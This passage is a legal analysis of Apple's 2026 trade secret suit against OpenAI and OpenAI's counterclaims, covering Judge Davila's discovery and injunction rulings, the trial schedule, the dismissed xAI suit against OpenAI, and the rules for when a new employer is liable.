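The judge was less willing to let Apple see records of OpenAI's product development. Apple had asked for every document on OpenAI's research into metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware, and Davila left that request for ordinary discovery. He postponed deciding all requests that used the term "Apple Originated Information", which he found "amorphous as currently defined", and gave Apple five days to propose a narrower definition. According to 凤凰网's *苹果诉OpenAI窃取商业秘密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apple had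 also sought information about the work its former employees produced at OpenAI. Those records might show whether OpenAI used Apple's secrets, so Apple gained less on that question than on how OpenAI recruited.

OpenAI had objected that Apple wanted to "rummage through" a competitor's files. Davila thought the objection "not entirely frivolous" and accepted that complying would be onerous, but he noted that Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of its alleged secrets. OpenAI will probably need to provide a similar list before it can ask to search Apple's files for its own alleged secrets.

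In the most quoted remark from his order, Davila called Apple's concern about evidence "well-taken", but he did not find that anyone at OpenAI had destroyed evidence. Apple was worried about losing logs and metadata, the records a device keeps of when someone opened, copied or deleted a file. Ordinary use can overwrite these. The two sides' experts disagreed about what had happened on Liu's devices, and the defendants pointed out that Apple did not argue that Liu or his colleague had deleted anything. Davila declined to weigh the experts' findings on deletion. He agreed that evidence might disappear, which was enough for good cause.

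The next day the defense asked him to reconsider part of the order. Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's hearing record includes an agreement to produce documents from July 2025, when OpenAI acquired io. That start date appears to exclude io's work before the merger.

Apple won more material later in the month. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to give further details of its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. Davila may have been ruling on the requests he had postponed. Some of the evidence may have led Apple to lengthen the list of alleged secrets in its proposed new complaint. If the defendants met their deadlines, Apple had the first forensic images by 18 October.

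### The hearing of 14 October and the agreed order

OpenAI filed its accusation about the returning employee hours before the hearing, but Davila was there to consider Apple's request for a preliminary injunction and the defendants' motion to dismiss.

The two sides were closer to agreement on the injunction than they had suggested publicly. 9to5Mac reported that after suing, Apple wrote to OpenAI and offered not to seek one if OpenAI met five conditions. OpenAI would have to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, halt any continuing use or disclosure, preserve evidence, allow forensic inspections of devices and accounts, and search its own systems. By Apple's account, OpenAI accepted the first three, but the companies could not agree on the inspections and searches.

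On 3 August, Apple asked Davila to bar OpenAI from soliciting or acquiring Apple's proprietary information and from using any it already had, according to the Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI called the request "completely unnecessary" because it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets. The main practical disagreement was therefore over how far Apple could check this.

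The Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires a company seeking a preliminary injunction to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction. Davila told the lawyers he was "highly likely" to grant one, so he was presumably inclined to think that Apple had met this test.

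Still, the remark was a prediction, and he could have changed his mind. An order not to do something OpenAI says it has no wish to do would also burden it little, so Apple had an easy argument on the balance of hardships. Davila was more skeptical of a request that would have burdened OpenAI more. Apple had proposed a forensic inspection of every device and repository containing its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask", Claims Journal reported. Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit inspections to a small number of the employees who had moved.

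The lawyers then agreed to draft an order that would "moot" Apple's motion, so Davila would no longer need to decide it. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, reports that OpenAI will not use the disputed secrets and will collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. OpenAI had already been willing in August to accept the ban on using the secrets. The imaging gives Apple part of the inspection it wanted, covering fewer than one in 25 of the roughly 400 people who had moved from Apple. It preserves what is on the devices but does not by itself let Apple's experts look through them.

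No account of the agreement describes an admission by OpenAI or a finding by Davila. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) suggested in its headline that OpenAI "seemingly admits" to having them, but the reported terms do not support that. OpenAI promised not to use the information while denying that it had any. The figure of 14 means at most that 14 people's devices might hold relevant evidence, not that those people took something.

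Apple said in November that the court had "already ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information, whereas Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, writes that OpenAI agreed "voluntarily". OpenAI did consent before any ruling, but after Davila had said he would probably rule against it. Consenting let OpenAI negotiate the terms rather than risk having him impose them.

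If Davila signed the draft as an order, he could hold OpenAI in contempt for breaking it. The October reports describe the agreement but don't mention his signature, though Apple's later statement implies that he signed. Apple's word "stop" is more misleading than "ordered" because it suggests that Davila had found OpenAI was using Apple's secrets, which he had not.

### The motion to dismiss

Davila also took the motion to dismiss under submission on 14 October, meaning he would rule on it later. No ruling had been reported by 27 November, when the defendants withdrew the motion. Apple's claims therefore go forward, but he has not ruled that they are legally sound.

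If Davila accepts the new version of the complaint that Apple proposed on 30 November, the defendants will have to respond and could ask him to dismiss all or part of it.

### The schedule and the counterclaims

Before the judge set a date, The Guardian reported that the trial would probably take place in October 2027, though OpenAI had said it could be ready as early as June. Davila chose a date in between. At the October conference he told the lawyers to work toward 19 July, and on 28 October he made the schedule official, according to Mendes (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*. TecStudio's *Juiz marca para julho de 2027 julgamento do processo da Apple* (2026) gives the main dates:

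- 5 February 2027: the parties finish producing documents.
- 12 March: fact discovery closes, including the questioning of witnesses.
- 31 March: the parties name their expert witnesses.
- 1 June: the lead lawyers meet to discuss a settlement and prepare for trial.
- 19 July: the trial begins.

The June meeting is a routine step in federal cases and is no sign that the companies are close to settling.

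This calendar leaves OpenAI little time for its counterclaims. The deadline for documents falls thirty weeks after Apple sued but only ten weeks after OpenAI countersued. Apple might not answer until 18 December, which would leave seven weeks before the deadline. If Apple asks Davila to dismiss the counterclaims, the two sides could spend much of that time arguing about whether OpenAI can pursue them.

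OpenAI could ask for more time, but it would have to explain why it had not asked sooner. On 14 October, nine days before the joint scheduling proposal was due, it had told the court about possible counterclaims.

The accusation about the returning employee is probably narrow enough to fit, since most of the evidence would come from him and a few executives and product teams at Apple. A court can usually make a company produce its senior managers for questioning wherever they work, so OpenAI should be able to question the vice president of operations in Asia. The employee could be harder to reach. OpenAI's filing mentions Singapore, so he may work abroad, and OpenAI may then need Apple's cooperation or a foreign court's help to question him.

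The supplier claims are a bigger problem, because formal requests through foreign courts for evidence from Asian manufacturers often take months.

Davila set the July date for Apple's case a month before OpenAI filed its counterclaims, and no decision has been reported on whether a jury will hear both together. The counterclaims are part of the same lawsuit by default, but Davila could order separate trials for convenience, to avoid prejudice or to save time. The claims about Apple's exit procedures fit best with Apple's case, since the same witnesses would explain how files reached former employees' iCloud accounts. The supplier claims have the least in common with Apple's case and are the most likely to be tried later.

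The claim about the returning employee falls somewhere in between. His alleged conduct involves different files and a different device from Apple's accusations. Apple has already told the court that the matter is unrelated to its case, and would naturally argue the same for a separate trial. OpenAI would probably prefer a single jury, which might be less inclined to see Apple purely as a victim after hearing that Apple's own recruit had taken files. Davila could regard that as useful context or as a distraction. He also has a practical reason to keep the claims together, because both require jurors to learn what a trade secret is and when an employer is responsible for a recruit.

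### What the court has done about the returning employee

Davila has made no findings about the returning employee. The schedule gives both companies until March to gather evidence, so OpenAI has time to investigate. None of the reported orders requires Apple to search for OpenAI's files, hand over the employee's devices or keep him away from particular products.

The judge's different treatment of the two companies does not necessarily mean he believed Apple and doubted OpenAI, because they had asked him for different things. Apple had filed motions for early discovery and an injunction, supported by an expert's examination of Liu's laptop and a list of alleged secrets. OpenAI had added an unsworn supplement to a scheduling document. It is not reported to have sought early discovery or an injunction, and judges do not normally order remedies that nobody has requested.

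The discovery order could not have reflected any view of OpenAI's accusation, because it came before OpenAI's filing on the court's docket (numbers 175 and 176). The injunction concerned Apple's information, so Davila could have granted it without deciding whether the returning employee had taken anything. Both companies' accusations could be true. Even proof that Apple had received OpenAI's files would probably not have defeated Apple's motion, because a plaintiff's misconduct generally bars an injunction only if it relates directly to the claim before the court.

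A preliminary injunction would not have settled Apple's own accusations either. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that the findings a judge makes in granting one do not bind the court at trial, partly because the parties have not yet had a full chance to present their evidence.

Davila's reasoning on early discovery could also help OpenAI. If the returning employee has kept using the phones he allegedly sent files to on 2 June, six months of ordinary use may already have overwritten records of what he opened or forwarded. OpenAI could ask for prompt copies of those phones on the same ground that Davila accepted from Apple.

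## When a new employer is liable: xAI's suit against OpenAI and iyO's suit against a former executive

Copies of the returning employee's phones might prove what he took from OpenAI. They would be less useful against Apple, because a company is not automatically liable for what a recruit did before he joined. OpenAI relied on this rule in 2025 and 2026 to defeat a lawsuit by xAI, and Apple can make the same arguments against OpenAI.

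### xAI's accusations

xAI began by suing an individual. In August 2025 it accused Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its Grok chatbot, of taking its secrets shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI*, xAI said Li had admitted at a meeting to stealing files and "covering his tracks". Li has denied wrongdoing. xAI obtained a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, as the trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, recounts.

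In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging a "deeply troubling pattern" of hiring people who knew Grok's source code or how xAI launches data centers (Brittain, *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*). xAI said OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get this information. It alleged that Li had uploaded the source code to a personal cloud account and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code and other files to his own device. A senior finance executive had moved to a job at OpenAI that involved data centers, though xAI did not allege that he had downloaded anything.

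The main connection to OpenAI was a recruiter who exchanged messages with Li and Fraiture on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She also sent Li a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and xAI said he uploaded the code the next day.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company "does not need or want" anyone's trade secrets and that xAI was trying to bully employees who had exercised their right to leave, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says Musk's xAI Filed Secrets Suit to 'Bully' Ex-Workers*. OpenAI later said much the same about Apple. The claim that it doesn't need or want trade secrets has little legal weight, since a company can receive and use a secret it doesn't need.

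OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) made a stronger argument by separating what the engineers had allegedly done from what OpenAI had done. It said the recruiter's link led to ordinary hiring paperwork and that Li had put the code in his own account, not OpenAI's. By xAI's account, Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started at OpenAI. The motion also argued that the finance executive's access to secrets in his old job did not show that he was using them in his new one.

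Two earlier cases show what OpenAI wanted the court to require before a claim against a new employer could continue. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), an employee had allegedly met a competitor's chief executive repeatedly, downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and still had the files when he joined the competitor. The competitor said that the files were not on its systems but would not confirm that it had investigated him. The judge dismissed the claim against the competitor because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the employee took, used or disclosed its secrets after changing jobs. *Flexport v. Freightmate* (2025) was allowed to continue because the plaintiff alleged that its former employee had kept its source code and that his new company had quickly launched a product with similar functions.

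### The two dismissals

Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same federal district as Judge Davila, dismissed xAI's claims on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, but xAI had sued only OpenAI in this case. She found that the timing of the departures and the messages with the recruiter did not plausibly show that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to steal.

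Lin also looked at the employees one by one. Li had never started at OpenAI, so he could not have used anything there. Two others had kept xAI work chats on their own devices and shared them with an unidentified third party. Another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after joining OpenAI. Lin found that none of this amounted to a plausible claim against OpenAI, and was concerned that a broader rule would expose a company to liability whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files, even if nobody used the files.

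Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that when xAI asked for six months to investigate, she refused and said the company should have looked into the facts before suing.

The new complaint focused on a presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results, because its own work was "lagging". OpenAI had already told the court that the presentation never took place, but Lin had to assume that it did when ruling on a motion to dismiss.

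Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She considered questions about previous jobs routine in hiring. If such questions counted as inducement, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work."

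The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* says the June ruling held that the "passive receipt of information" is not misappropriation. That is true only if the recipient has no reason to know that someone obtained the information improperly. Tishler also overstated the requirement when she told Ars Technica, in a comment her firm Beck Reed Riden quoted, that xAI had to show OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. Knowingly acquiring a secret is enough under the statute, although evidence of use makes a case much stronger.

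xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal expenses. There is no reported decision on the appeal or the fees. Davila would have to follow a published Ninth Circuit decision on the law, whereas he may treat Lin's rulings only as persuasive.

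Davila took a similar view in *Apple v. Rivos* (2023), a case Apple brought against a chip start-up that had hired its engineers. He wrote that an employee's "mere possession" of Apple's information did not support an inference that the employee had used or disclosed it at Rivos. OpenAI quoted this decision against xAI.

### iyO and Dan Sargent

iyO, a start-up that makes an AI device worn in the ear, also began with an individual. In July 2025 it sued Dan Sargent, a former executive, in a California state court for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. The suit concerned his meetings with Tang Tan, who was then building io. Sargent had left iyO the previous December and by July was working for Apple, Fortune (2025) reported.

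In October Sargent asked the court to dismiss the suit under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of claims that target protected speech. Daily Journal's *Engineer backed by Altman and Ive fights iyO trade secrets suit* (2025) reports that he argued the law protected any disclosures he had made. No outcome has been reported.

iyO already had a separate federal case against OpenAI over the name "io", which it said was too similar to its own. In March 2026 it added trade secret claims to that case and named Tan as a defendant. It now alleged that Sargent had downloaded confidential files and handed them to Tan, and that Tan had been given access to computer drawings, prototypes and internal design details. iyO said this had accelerated io's work, according to 9to5Mac.

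iyO's allegations are unproven, but they include much of what xAI's complaint lacked. They name a person at the receiving company and describe what he got and how it helped. Reports of the two cases do not say that Sargent gave anything to Apple, and his job there would not by itself make Apple liable for what he allegedly gave Tan.

### How an employer becomes liable

A trade secret's owner can sue the new employer for its own misappropriation if someone acting for the company acquires, discloses or uses the secret with the necessary knowledge. According to the decisions OpenAI cited against xAI, a company that gets a secret from a third person is liable only if it knows or has reason to know both that the information is a trade secret and that the person acquired it improperly or is breaking a duty by disclosing it.

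Even if Apple's executives had no reason for suspicion in July, OpenAI's message of 9 October gave Apple a reason to check the source of any information from the former employee. Apple would find it harder to excuse any use of that information that began after that date.

The employer may also be liable for inducing the recruit to break his duty of secrecy. Tishler suggests that xAI would have needed something like a recruiter's explicit instruction to bring confidential material, or a job offer that depended on bringing it. A good salary is weak evidence of inducement, because companies also pay well for skill.

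Finally, an employer can be vicariously liable, which means it is legally responsible for a wrong its employee commits. The trade secret's owner then does not have to prove that a manager knew about it. But the person must generally have been working for the company at the time, and the wrong must have been connected with his job.

In some states, a trade secret owner can also argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that he will inevitably use the owner's secrets. California rejects this argument, Tishler explains, because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor. So OpenAI cannot win just by showing that the returning employee now works on similar products at Apple.

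### OpenAI's claim against Apple

The Next Web predicted in July that OpenAI would argue "the other side of the same line" it had defended against xAI. OpenAI could still use the same argument while it was only a defendant in Apple's case. It began arguing the other side when it filed its counterclaims in November.

The man was still working for OpenAI when he allegedly sent the files to his personal accounts, so Apple would not ordinarily be vicariously liable for the transfers. To hold Apple liable, OpenAI would need evidence that Apple had encouraged him, or that he did something with the files after he returned.

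Even proof that he still had every file while working at Apple might not be enough to make Apple liable, given *Alert Enterprise* and *Rivos*. Apple could make the same argument about his phones that OpenAI made about Li's cloud account. Apple's position would be much weaker if the phones showed that he had opened a supplier file in July and sent its contents to an Apple colleague. He would then have disclosed the information as an Apple employee, probably as part of his work.

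The alleged July presentation would supply most of what is missing. If the man was back at Apple and briefed senior staff as part of his job, OpenAI could argue that Apple was vicariously liable for any secret he disclosed. It could also argue that Apple acquired the secret through the executives who heard it, but it would then have to show what they knew or should have realized about the secret's source.

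Apple's best defense may be Lin's June ruling, because xAI's amended complaint also relied on a presentation. But Li was a job candidate, and an interviewer needs to hear about a candidate's work to judge his ability. That reason would not apply to a briefing by someone Apple had already rehired, especially if it covered a competitor's unreleased products. Apple could still argue that the rehired employee volunteered more than it asked for.

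OpenAI's lawyers criticized xAI for failing to say which trade secrets Li had presented, who had heard them, and why the listeners should have known that he was not allowed to share them. OpenAI will need to answer the same questions, and its public description of the presentation gives little detail about which secrets were presented. The one listener it has identified is a vice president of operations, who would probably recognize a competitor's factory prices as confidential. That helps OpenAI argue that the listener should have known the information was not supposed to be shared.

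Evidence that Apple used the information would also help OpenAI, and *Flexport* shows what kind may be enough at an early stage. OpenAI has not publicly offered any such evidence about HomeView. Tishler writes that it can be nearly impossible for an outsider to trace a particular ability of an AI model to a stolen file. Hardware is easier to check, because OpenAI's engineers can take an Apple device apart and compare its coatings and seals with their own.

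The xAI case could also weaken some of OpenAI's other counterclaims. OpenAI told Lin that California's trade secret statute displaced xAI's claims for interference and unfair competition. Apple can quote that argument against any state-law claim that depends on the returning employee.

### Transfers timed in Singapore

OpenAI says the man sent some files just after midnight in Singapore, which raises the question of whether an American statute applies. Courts generally presume that federal laws cover only conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The Department of Justice's *1140. Extraterritoriality* explains that Congress extended the criminal laws against trade secret theft and economic espionage to conduct abroad if it has some connection to the United States.

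Section 1837 of the chapter that now includes the DTSA extends the chapter to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under American law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Congress wrote this for criminal cases in 1996 and left it unchanged when it added private lawsuits twenty years later. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that section 1837 covers private lawsuits too. Davila does not have to follow that court, but its reading fits the text because the section refers to the whole chapter.

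Apple Inc. is a California corporation, so on this reading the DTSA covers its own conduct anywhere. Whether it covers the man's conduct is less clear, since the reports do not give his nationality. If he is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, OpenAI would need to point to an act in the United States that furthered the misappropriation. A briefing for executives at Apple's California headquarters could well qualify. Copying files from an American server might also qualify, though its connection to the United States is weaker.

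His employment contract could complicate the case, because large companies often employ overseas staff through local subsidiaries. If a Singapore subsidiary employed him, OpenAI would have to explain why Apple Inc. was responsible for what he did there. Evidence that he had briefed Apple Inc.'s own executives would largely solve this problem.

### What OpenAI could recover

Under the DTSA, Davila could forbid Apple to use or disclose OpenAI's secrets and order it to protect them, for example by finding and isolating the files. Any limits he placed on the former employee's work could not conflict with California's protection of people who change jobs. In exceptional circumstances, when a ban would be unfair, he could let Apple keep using a secret for a limited time in return for a royalty.

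An early order against the returning employee would probably harm OpenAI less than the order against Li harmed xAI. Tishler points out that by keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI also removed its basis for arguing that OpenAI had used his files. The returning employee has allegedly already given his presentation, so keeping him away from Apple's product teams now would not remove that part of OpenAI's claim.

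OpenAI could recover its actual losses and any additional gain Apple made from the misappropriation. The losses may be hard to calculate because OpenAI has not started selling the device and has no lost sales to count. Apple's gain might be easier to estimate if a test report had saved its engineers months of work. The court could instead award a reasonable royalty, but the statute allows this for "unauthorized disclosure or use" and does not mention acquisition. If executives heard a secret and Apple did nothing with it, an injunction might help OpenAI more than money.

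If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the ordinary damages, so an award of $10 million could become $30 million. The court can also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in such a case, or if the owner brought its claim in bad faith. OpenAI is relying on the bad-faith rule against xAI. Apple could do the same against OpenAI if it showed that OpenAI had known its accusation was baseless, but a loss for OpenAI would not be enough by itself.

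In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize property without warning the person who has it. The owner must show, among other things, that the person would otherwise hide or destroy it. OpenAI told Apple about the files in October and then accused the man publicly, so a seizure now would come as little surprise.

A trade secret owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. For conduct in June and July 2026, that period could not end before the summer of 2029. If Davila dismissed the trade secret counterclaim without barring OpenAI from refiling it, OpenAI would have time to gather more evidence first.
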